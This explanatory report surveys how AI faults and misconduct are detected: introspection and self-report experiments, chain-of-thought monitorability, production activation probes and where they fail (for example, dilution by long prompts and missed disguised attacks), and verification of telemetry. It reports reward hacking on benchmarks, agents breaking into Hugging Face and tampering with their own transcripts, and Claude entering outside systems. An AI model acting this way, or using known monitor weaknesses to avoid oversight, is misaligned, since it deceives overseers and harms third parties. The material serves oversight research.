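| Loop probes and the assistant axis | The model's activations | Unavailable for closed models |

Only the measure in the first row can be computed from output probabilities alone, and how well it works depends on how many of them the provider reveals. In Chen and colleagues' 300-problem test, the instability score's AUROC fell from 0.657 with the 50 likeliest tokens to 0.626 with ten. Of the activation-based methods, only the probe for invented facts can be used on a closed model, because an outsider can run that model's text through an open model and read the activations there. A loop probe might also work this way, but De Negri and colleagues trained a separate one for each model.

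## Asking a model to report its own state

Anyone who can use a chatbot can ask it whether something is wrong, without access to its probabilities or activations. Read literally, a rule that AI systems must detect their own collapse would call for this kind of self-report. The rule could also let something other than the model do the reporting. Each arrangement depends on different parts still working:

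| What reports the fault | How | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | It answers a question in words | Every step from registering the fault to writing the answer |
| A component inside the same system | A probe runs beside the model and reads its activations | The probe, and the chips and software it shares with the model |
| An independent system | A separate machine reads a copy of the activations or text | The separate machine, and a link that delivers an unaltered copy |

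### Inserting a known thought

A model's account of itself is hard to check, because a model trained on human writing can describe an inner state convincingly whether or not it has one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) addressed this problem by creating the state the model had to report. For each of 50 random words, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that word, then subtracted its average activations for other words. The resulting concept vector is like the persona vectors described earlier, but represents a word instead of a trait.

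Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a thought into it, added a vector to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything. For example, if the activations are (3, 1) and the vector is (0.5, 2), adding the vector at strength 2 gives (4, 5). A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming it, and then named it correctly. If the model had named the thought first, it could have inferred the injection from reading its own answer.

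Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. None of the commercial Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors also didn't make the model answer yes to unrelated questions, which suggests it was registering the injection and not just becoming more likely to say yes.

This is still far from a usable alarm. A model that falsely reported a thought 1% of the time would have a 37% chance of making no false reports in 100 trials. In the earlier example of a million sessions with 100 failures, that model would catch 20 failures and raise 9,999 false alarms. Detection also depends on how the question is worded. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, just 2 of 50 trials suggested that it had detected the concept. Operators usually have to ask this way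 because they can't describe a fault before they know what it is. Random vectors, which are probably more like a malfunction than a concept is, had to be stronger for the model to detect them, and even then it reported them in only 9 of 100 trials.

### What a "yes" is worth

A disturbed model may say yes without having detected anything. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that an injection can shift a model's output scores in general, and this shift could fully explain apparent success on yes-or-no questions. Lindsey's unrelated questions guard against this, but without such a check, a "yes" is weak evidence of detection. The paper found better evidence in Llama 3.1 8B, which identified the disturbed sentence among ten far more often than chance, but only when the injection was in its early layers.

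Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass Lindsey's test just by detecting that something is odd. They compare changes to the activations with matching changes to the prompt. A general anomaly detector would flag both, while a model with access to its own state would flag only the changed activations. An alarm that can't distinguish a strange request from a fault in the model would go off whenever a user wrote something unusual.

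Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how the open model Gemma 3 27B produces these reports. Some patterns in its activations respond to the injection and suppress later patterns that would produce the answer "no". Before post-training, the model claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. After post-training, it made no false reports but detected only 10.8% of injections. The model can register far more injections than it normally reports. When the team removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false reports to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector instead raised detection on new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false reports.

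In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied any injection even though its internal layers carried a clear signal, but the signal faded in the last few layers. When they gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's self-report is a poor measure of its internal state if it depends this heavily on the prompt. A probe at the right layer might pick up the same signal without the document.

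Training can also teach the skill. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to report brief injections of concepts that were not in its training. Singh and colleagues caution that such training may give a model a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. That mechanism could still be enough for an operator if real faults resembled the injections, but it isn't safe to assume they do.

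### Stated confidence

A statement of confidence is a more familiar kind of self-report. A model is well calibrated if the answers it calls 80% certain are right 80% of the time. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models could act on knowledge of their own internal states, without relying on such statements. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong evidence of some of these abilities. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that results depend on the type of question and on whether a model tends to be over- or underconfident. Models had limited success at predicting their own answers.

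Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue in *Quantifying Self-Awareness of Knowledge in Large Language Models* that much of a model's apparent self-knowledge comes from cues in the question. For example, almost anyone would struggle to name the mayor of a small village in 1953, so a model can predict from the question alone that it will get the answer wrong. Confidence based on these cues is useless as a warning of collapse, because the question does not change when the model breaks.

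Training can make stated confidence misleading too. Suppose a scoring program gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right earns an average of 0.2 points by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so training favours the guess. If a wrong answer costs c points and the chance of being right is p, a guess earns

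p − c(1 − p)

on average. Admitting ignorance then pays better whenever p is below c/(1 + c). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is at least 75% sure.

The hallucination probes described earlier improved on Llama 3.3 70B's own decisions about when to answer, though they also blocked many correct answers.

### When the fault reaches the report

The main objection to self-report is that a fault can also disable the mechanism that produces the report. Suppose a model with a working reporting mechanism reports a fault with probability q, and a share s of faults disable that mechanism. The model then reports a share q(1 − s) of its faults. If q is 90% and s is 80%, it reports only 18% of them. Experiments that briefly disturb a healthy model mostly measure q and reveal little about s.

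A disturbed model can still report some facts about its own state. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed eight open models as the models read a sentence, either by adding random noise to their activations or by setting some activations to zero. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all eight were right at least about 80% of the time when asked which of two sentences the team had disturbed. When judging a single sentence, the models falsely reported a disturbance at most 12.6% of the time. At the highest strength tested, most detected noise at least 95.9% of the time and zeroed activations at least 66% of the time.

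But the team disturbed only that sentence, not the question or answer, and kept the disturbance weak enough that the models still answered at least 95% of easy questions correctly. In the formula, this means they kept s close to zero.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) continued the disturbance while the model wrote. In one example, the researchers strengthened an internal pattern related to cooking while asking the model for advice on organising closets. Smaller models stayed off topic, while some others recovered partway through. The results can't separate the effects of size, design and training, but they show that a model can sometimes correct itself while the disturbance continues.

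### Models with lasting damage

A fault in the weights or chips could affect every token, including those in the report. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, is a convenient way to test this. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) asked four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantised and how many bits they used. The title refers to a condition in which patients can't recognise their own impairment. The models' answers barely changed between 16 and 8 bits, and changed inconsistently at 4 bits. Showing the models their own writing didn't help.

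A linear probe, however, could tell the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions apart almost perfectly from the activations just after the first quantised layer. A similar classifier given only the models' text was right slightly less than 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The activations therefore contained information that the models couldn't report, which is strong evidence for reading activations directly instead of asking the model. The result may differ from the noise experiments because quantisation affects everything the model computes, so the model has no undisturbed part of the prompt to compare with.

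Quantisation to 8 bits usually does little harm, so a model's failure to report it isn't a serious lapse. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) studied more serious damage, using eight models that were damaged or compressed in seven ways and tested on 16 tasks. The damaged models still wrote fluent answers in the requested form, and their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. None of the tested signals that work without an answer key predicted the loss well across models, and the best explained 38% of the variation.

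Wang and Bagci conclude that operators need questions with known answers or human oversight to detect such damage. Their results also help with choosing the questions. Facts with rare answers disappeared first and the capitals of well-known countries were among the last, so a model that still answers "Paris" may already have lost much of what it knew. Models also lost the ability to write an answer before the ability to choose one from a list. A badly damaged model might therefore still answer yes or no when asked if it is working properly, but the answer could be wrong.

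*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a version of Llama 2 13B that the researchers had deliberately damaged. When asked whether it knew the story of Cinderella, the model answered that it was familiar with it, but its attempt to tell the story included the words "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me". The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often damaged models overstate their abilities.

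### A sensor built into the model

Dai and Fan (2026), in *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, argue that the model should still be the source of truth about its own condition. An operator's records show the chosen settings, but the chips may not follow them. On one type of Apple hardware, for example, the software multiplied numbers from a 32-bit file at half precision.

They tested nine number formats, from 32 bits down to 2. An unmodified Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters named its own format correctly 11.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. They then built a sensor into it in three parts:

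- A special token near the start of every conversation has stored values that round differently in each format.
- An added attention head carries the resulting pattern to every later token.
- Added neurons, the only part that needed training, turn the pattern into words.

With the sensor, the Qwen model named the right format in 99.9% of trials, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 98.9%. This is the clearest evidence that a model can accurately report a lasting condition of its own computation. But the sensor works only under the conditions its designers prepared it for. On three other combinations of chips and software, it was right in 44–78% of trials, and it usually misnamed formats outside its training.

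The experiment also shows that such a sensor can keep reporting after it breaks. When Dai and Fan silenced the added attention head, the Qwen model's correct reports fell from 216 out of 216 to 71. It still answered in the usual form but often named the wrong format. An alarm triggered by missing reports, like those engineers use for equipment that sends a regular signal to show it is working, would have missed this fault. A probe could read the same pattern without passing it through the layers that write the answer, which would leave fewer parts to fail.

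### Written reasoning as a report

The chain of thought is a kind of self-report that nobody has to request. It has an advantage over asking the model about its state, because the model may need the written steps to solve a hard problem. It can also reveal a fault that the model does not report. For example, another system could check the text for the circular reasoning that often comes before a loop.

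A model that can't do a task without writing out its reasoning may still leave things out of the text, though. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found cases where monitoring such reasoning failed. The experiments covered only harmless behaviour, in models with up to 31 billion parameters.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called written reasoning a promising but fragile way to oversee AI systems. Recent evidence supports their warning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' limited control over their written reasoning as reassuring. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent.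 *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind calling its Gemini 4 Argon model "more challenging" to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning remains legible and informative.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is finding a similar decline in new models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, says that the decline affects several of the properties that make models monitorable. AISI uses "monitorable" to cover how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, so the decline matters for detecting mistakes as well as misconduct.

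Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline in monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models specifically to produce informative reasoning made them easier to monitor, including models whose monitorability had already declined. The paper leaves open how well those gains would survive further training.

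## Activation monitors in commercial use

Some AI developers now run probes on real traffic, mostly to catch particular kinds of misconduct. Google uses them to spot people who ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks, and other companies want to catch models cheating on their tasks. In these systems, a failure is whatever behaviour the developer trained the probe to recognise. It is rarely a collapse, because the next session usually starts afresh, although cheating can persist across sessions if training rewards it.

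Probes are attractive because they add little to the computing bill. They reuse activations that the monitored model has already computed, whereas having an equally capable language model review every session might double the bill.

### From token scores to a human decision

Probes make too many mistakes to act alone, so developers usually place them at the start of a series of checks:

1. The probe scores each token, or each step that an agent takes.
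2. Software combines these into one score for the session so far.
3. If that score crosses a threshold, a slower and more expensive reviewer, usually another language model, reads the session.
4. A person decides what to do about the cases that the reviewer can't dismiss.

The second step matters because averaging can hide a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5, every ordinary token scores −1, and the alarm fires when the average is above zero. With 50 ordinary tokens around the request, the average is 3 and the alarm fires. If the same request is in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is −0.94 and the alarm doesn't fire.

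A running average avoids this dilution. After each token with score s, the software computes

E(new) = αs + (1 − α)E(old)

and keeps the highest value so far. With α = 0.5, E climbs almost to 5 during the harmful request, however much text came before it. But one stray token with a score of 5 after a run of −1s lifts E to 2, which is enough to set off the alarm.

### Gemini and very long prompts

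Google DeepMind's researchers ran into both problems in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. These long prompts were mostly computer code, and some contained a harmful request at the start, at the end or before the last block of code.

The probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of the long attacks. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%. Its weights have to add up to 1, so many ordinary tokens can together outweigh an important one. A token weighted 1,000 times as heavily as an ordinary token gets half the total weight among 1,000 ordinary tokens, but only 0.1% among a million.

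The team's MultiMax design counts only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned scores. It missed 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, and a version with 20 learned scores flagged 82% of them. A maximum can rise but never fall as a prompt gets longer. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one that did. The robot probe that gave more than three warnings per attempt had the same weakness.

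The design that the team chose for further tests is a compromise. It takes every window of ten neighbouring tokens and computes

window score = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

where vⱼ is a token's score and aⱼ its learned weight, then keeps the highest window. With equal weights, one token at 5 among nine at −1 gives −0.4, while ten tokens at 5 give 5.

| Error in tests | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewer |
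|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
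| Disguised attacks missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The new design largely solved the problem of length, but it still missed about twice as many multi-turn and disguised attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read the prompts themselves. The team calls its best probes comparable to the language models, based on a weighted error of 2.64% for the chosen probe and 2.04% for Flash. This measure counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That is reasonable when attacks are rare, but it means the probe's 2.64% is not the share of attacks it misses.

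Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked. It missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts, but training it cost 22 times as much. The main benefit of the new design was therefore that it achieved good results on long prompts at a much lower cost. An automated search through about 2,500 designs, starting from an attention probe, also found one that relies on maxima, with a weighted error of 2.53%.

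### Sharing the work with a reviewer

Running the chosen probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed for a language model to read the prompt. The team combined the two by giving the probe two thresholds. The software accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain prompts in between to Gemini.

Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The probe costs almost nothing, so roughly one prompt in 50 went to Flash. Sending more prompts to Flash lowered the error up to a point, after which it rose again. On the prompts where the probe was most certain, it apparently made better decisions than Flash. However, the error bars are wide and most overlap.

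A second check helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Out of a million ordinary short prompts, the chosen probe would flag about 7,000 with a single threshold. If Flash reviewed those 7,000 and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, it would wrongly uphold about 21 of the flags. The true number is probably higher, because both have trouble telling legitimate security questions from attacks. Flash also can't catch attacks that the probe lets through.

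These results informed Google's use of probes on live Gemini traffic. The results cover only what users send to the model, and the team didn't investigate whether a probe could flag an answer partway through. Probing a request can warn the operator about the user's intentions in time to act before the model answers, but the warning is no reason to expect the model itself to break down.

### Probes for cheating

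Reward hacking means getting a high reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, for example by stealing the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grading program. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) measured it in three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. Between 50% and 96% of attempts involved reward hacking. Goodfire sells monitors of this kind, so it benefits commercially if the problem is large and the probes work.

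The 96% rate depends heavily on which behaviours are counted. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem independently, which is clearly cheating. They also include recognising that a task is an evaluation and reasoning about its hidden tests, but a model could do either and still solve the problem honestly. The rate may therefore be well above the share of attempts with a stolen or copied answer.

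Goodfire found the signal by the same kind of subtraction that produces persona vectors, using simple, made-up examples of code. To find out what the direction represents, the team looked for the passages of internet text that gave the highest readings. One described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another described an image-translation program that secretly stored information it would need later.

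These passages are good evidence that the direction represents something broader than a quirk of the code examples. They also suggest a possible source of false alarms. Both describe someone or something else gaming a test, so a model reviewing another program for cheating might also score highly. The claim that models "know" they are cheating goes further than this evidence, since a model doesn't necessarily use a signal just because it is readable.

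Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that language models reading the chain of thought had missed, and that the probes generalised well beyond their training data. Catching cheating that a model doesn't mention in its text would be valuable because that text can be incomplete or altered. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Models involved in the incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

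High precision is easy to achieve on benchmarks with this much hacking, though, because an alarm that fired on every attempt would be right 50–96% of the time. At the upper end, 100 attempts would include only four honest ones, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. A developer would learn more from a test on ordinary work where cheating is uncommon.

Whether such a probe warns in advance also depends on what counts as reward hacking. An alarm raised when a model reasons about hidden tests could come many steps before the model submits a copied answer, in time to pause the attempt. But if that reasoning already counts as reward hacking, the alarm only detects it.

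Goodfire also proposes using the alarms to find broken training environments and impossible tasks that encourage models to cheat. This use can tolerate many more mistakes. If a probe with a false-alarm rate of 5% fires on 60 of 100 attempts at one task, an engineer has good reason to inspect that task, even without knowing which of the 60 alarms are real. Goodfire is still studying how much these measures reduce reward hacking. Optimising against a monitor can make it less reliable, so a developer who uses the alarms to change a model's training must check that the probe still works afterwards.

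### What OpenAI and Anthropic run

OpenAI's monitoring has become more elaborate over the past year. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) described a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that read the sessions of OpenAI's own coding agents after they ended, including the agents' reasoning and tool use, and sent suspicious cases to people.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system whose lowest layer, by October, consisted of activation probes. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation sit above the probes, followed by a human response. The system is meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates. OpenAI applies its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

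OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to get past the monitors. The audits are especially important for estimating how much the system misses, because recorded incidents are ones that somebody noticed. Even if reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions that raised no alarm and found no failures, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 such sessions contained a failure, which could still mean almost 1,000 failures in a million such sessions.

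*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic reads its models' activations. The company found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a text monitor to read. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider those tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so Anthropic has to use other checks to catch what they miss.

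Text searches are still useful for investigating past events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude was supposed to be working in a simulation but had a real internet connection by mistake, and got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The review found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and no others as serious.

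The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, left out the set that contained it. Staff came across that set in August while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. A better probe or a lower threshold wouldn't have helped, because nobody had run a monitor on those sessions.

### Failures nobody named in advance

All these systems start from a description of what to look for, such as a cyberattack or a rigged test, so they may miss a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Detectors that don't need labelled examples have the same limitation, because somebody still has to decide what to look for. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, built detectors for harmful text from single neurons in open models, choosing the neurons by what makes them fire and how they affect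 the output. These generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

An anomaly detector needs only a record of normal operation. A simple one takes n measurements, compares each with its normal average μ and standard deviation σ, and adds up the squared differences:

D² = Σ((xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²

If the measurements vary independently and follow bell curves, D² for n measurements has an average of n and a standard deviation of √(2n) in healthy sessions. A fault that shifts one measurement by ten standard deviations adds about 100 to D². That is an obvious rise of 22 standard deviations of D² when there are ten measurements, but only 1.1 when there are 4,000, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. A probe that reads only the affected measurement would register the full shift of ten. An engineer can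 improve the detector by using fewer measurements, but then has to guess which ones a future fault will affect.

The other difficulty is that unusual sessions are often healthy. A monitor set to flag the strangest 0.1% of last month's sessions will flag about 1,000 in every million even if nothing goes wrong. If a new customer then adds 10,000 sessions in a language the model rarely processes, and the monitor flags half of them as strange, that adds 5,000 false alarms. Srivastava's alarm for models trained on their own text had a similar problem, since it also fired on every model that had improved. Alarms for unusual sessions also take longer to check, because the reviewer doesn't know what kind of fault to look for.

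Anomaly detectors can also miss a failure because it is common. Most attempts in Goodfire's benchmarks involved reward hacking, so a detector trained on typical attempts might have treated reward hacking as normal and flagged the honest attempts.

Text descriptions of activations may help find unexpected problems without treating everything unusual as a fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one language model to describe a set of activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Both models get a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals. Nobody has to label examples or choose a behaviour in advance. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

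The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. In a benchmark, automated auditors investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the descriptions than without them, unlike the auditor in *Telling FIBS*. A person or another model must also read the descriptions and recognise that something is wrong, which is easier in an audit than across millions of live sessions.

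The absence of an alarm from these monitors is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A LessWrong discussion, *interpretability will not reliably find deceptive ai*, covers how much of a model somebody would need to understand to rule out hidden deception, and whether even 99.99% would be enough. One suggestion there is that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Understanding that much of a model is a long way off, and developers now focus less on complete explanations. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes work with nearer-term safety benefits. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

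An operator could still get some use from an anomaly detector by reviewing a fixed number of sessions instead of using a threshold. For example, staff might read the 50 most unusual sessions each day. The number of false alarms would then stay manageable when traffic changed. This would often be too slow to stop a failure in progress, but it could help staff discover new kinds of failure and train a probe to detect them.

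## Proving that reported telemetry is genuine

A company that reports its own telemetry could falsify it, as at least one car maker did with its emissions tests. Suppose a regulator requires a chatbot's operator to report every hour how often a loop probe fires, and the operator reports 0.2% of sessions. The operator may have run the probe on a smaller, steadier model than the one its customers use, or only on easy prompts. It may have miscalculated the figure, made it up, or left out its worst hours. Even if the operator did everything honestly, the probe may not detect loops.

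Four techniques can help an auditor rule out some of these problems. A hash-chained log makes altered or deleted records detectable. In attestation, a chip signs a statement of which code it ran. A proof of inference shows mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output. A fingerprint is a compact record of a model's activations, which someone with the same model can recompute.

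| What the auditor must establish | Hash-chained log | Attestation | Proof of inference | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model ran | No | Yes | Yes | If the auditor has the weights |
| On which input | No | Yes | Yes | If the auditor has the input |
| The operator computed the measurement correctly | No | If the signed code includes it | If the proof includes it | Approximately |
| Nobody removed a record | Yes, once it is in the log | No | No | No |
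| The measurement means what the operator claims | No | No | No | No |

A measurement that passes the first three tests is authentic, meaning that the stated code computed it from the stated model and input. It is valid only if it also passes the last test. In Zhang's experiment with GPT-2, the entropy alarm would have fired on a healthy run, and signing that reading would not have made the alarm correct. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) draws the same distinction for agencies that score funding proposals with a language model. Attestation can show that an agency used the declared model and scoring rules on an unaltered proposal, but it "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

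### Logs that show tampering

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, its hash. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. In a hash-chained log, each record's hash is computed from the record and the previous record's hash, so it depends on every earlier record.

A toy hash function shows how this works. Multiply the previous hash by 10, add the new reading, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Suppose the chain starts at 1 and the readings are the number of alarms in each hour. The operator later changes the third reading from 80 to 18:

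| Hour | Original reading | Original hash | Altered reading | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 22 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 15 | 41 | 15 | 41 |
| 3 | 80 | 5 | 18 | 40 |
| 4 | 14 | 64 | 14 | 26 |

The change alters every hash after it. Deleting the third hour would also be detectable, because the chain would end at 36 instead of 64. The toy function is easy to defeat, since also changing the fourth reading to 52 would bring the last hash back to 64. No one knows how to find such a replacement reading when the chain uses SHA-256.

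Even with the chain, the operator can alter the log, recompute all the later hashes and present the result as the original. The operator therefore has to give the latest hash to an outsider. If the regulator received 64 at the end of the fourth hour, a log that ends in 26 exposes the change. The operator can still rewrite anything recorded since it last gave out a hash, which is up to a day of records if it does so daily, or up to an hour if hourly.

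A lodged hash reveals little about the readings unless they have few possible values. For example, if a reading is always a whole number from 0 to 100, anyone who knows the previous hash can try all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

The log also has to be kept where the model can't alter it. Models involved in the break-in at Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts. If a model alters a record before the software hashes it, the false record will pass every later check. The logging program should therefore run on a separate machine that accepts new records but not edits. Bicakci's design keeps the log outside the protected environment in which the model runs.

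An auditor cannot use a chain to detect a reading that was never added to it. If the software writes a record every minute, even when nothing has happened, missing records will leave a visible gap. An auditor can also compare the number of sessions in the log with the number the operator billed. Neither check would have exposed the sessions that Anthropic left out of its first search for incidents, because those were internal tests with no customer to bill.

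### Signatures from trusted hardware

Some chips can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, whose memory is encrypted so that the machine's owner and operating system can't read or change it. The chip also holds a secret signing key. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the chip's attestation as

σ = Sign(hash of the code, nonce)

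where the nonce is a random number that the person checking has just chosen. The checker confirms that the signature leads back to the chip's manufacturer, that the hash matches code the checker already trusts, and that the nonce is the new one. Without the nonce, an operator could keep replaying an old signature from a day when everything was in order.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this method to test a secret model with secret questions:

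1. An enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs the hashes of its firmware and the image, together with the public half of the key.
2. The model's owner and the auditor check the signature and the hashes. The owner then encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
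4. The chip signs a record that ties the result to the hashes of the model, test program and questions. The enclave publishes this record in a public log.
5. When a customer later sends a prompt, an enclave compares the hash of the loaded model with the one in the log and stops if they differ. It returns a signed record that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

The prototype tested safety benchmarks, but the same steps should work for telemetry if the enclave's software includes the probe. The signature would then cover the probe's code as well as its score.

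Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, because the enclaves they used had no GPU. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The same processors cost $2.61 without the enclave, so doing without a GPU raised the cost about 22 times, and the enclave then slightly more than doubled it. The team expects that GPUs with built-in enclaves could cut the overhead to about five times.

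Attestation requires the auditor to trust the chip's maker. Whoever controls the signing key can sign a false reading that looks genuine. In the prototype, Amazon supplied both the secure hardware and the cloud it ran in. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves, including through side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from a chip's timing or power use. Duddu and He exclude side channels from their security claims. The signature covers the firmware version, so a checker can reject chips with a known flaw, but not those with a flaw only the attacker knows about. Running the same test on several makers' chips would make a false result harder to produce, but a single compromised chip would be enough to leak the model or the questions.

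An operator can also choose which genuine records to release. If it runs the same noisy test ten times and publishes only the best result, that result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the model's true performance, even though every signature is valid. The enclave in *Attestable Audits* publishes its own results, but the operator controls the machine's network connection and could block it, which the design doesn't defend against. A regulator could close this gap by sending a numbered nonce for each test and expecting one answer to each number.

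### FlashProve and proof without trust in the chip

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. In April 2026, Bicakci considered that such proofs still required too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters. On 2 November, Anthropic and its collaborators announced FlashProve, which they had tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way to confirm that a reply came from the model the developer named, and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

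In FlashProve, the operator first publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that binds the operator to one exact set of weights without revealing them. After the model replies to a request, a GPU produces a proof that the committed weights yield that reply. Anyone can then check the proof on an ordinary processor without the weights.

A proof can be much quicker to check than the computation itself because random questions expose errors cheaply. The matrix checksum described earlier compared row totals, which a cheat can defeat. The correct product in that example was

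[19 22; 43 50]

If a dishonest operator returns 20 and 21 in the top row, the row still adds up to 41 and the checksum passes. The checker can catch this by waiting until the operator has committed to an answer and then asking for the first column plus three times the second. The true top row gives 19 + 3 × 22 = 85, and the false one gives 20 + 3 × 21 = 83. The checker can find the correct value without multiplying the matrices. Combining the columns of B in the same way gives 23 and 31, and 1 × 23 + 2 × 31 = 85. An operator who can't predict the question can't choose errors that cancel. Real proof systems apply random checks to an encoded record of the whole computation. They derive the random numbers from a hash of what the operator has committed to, so the checker doesn't have to ask questions live.

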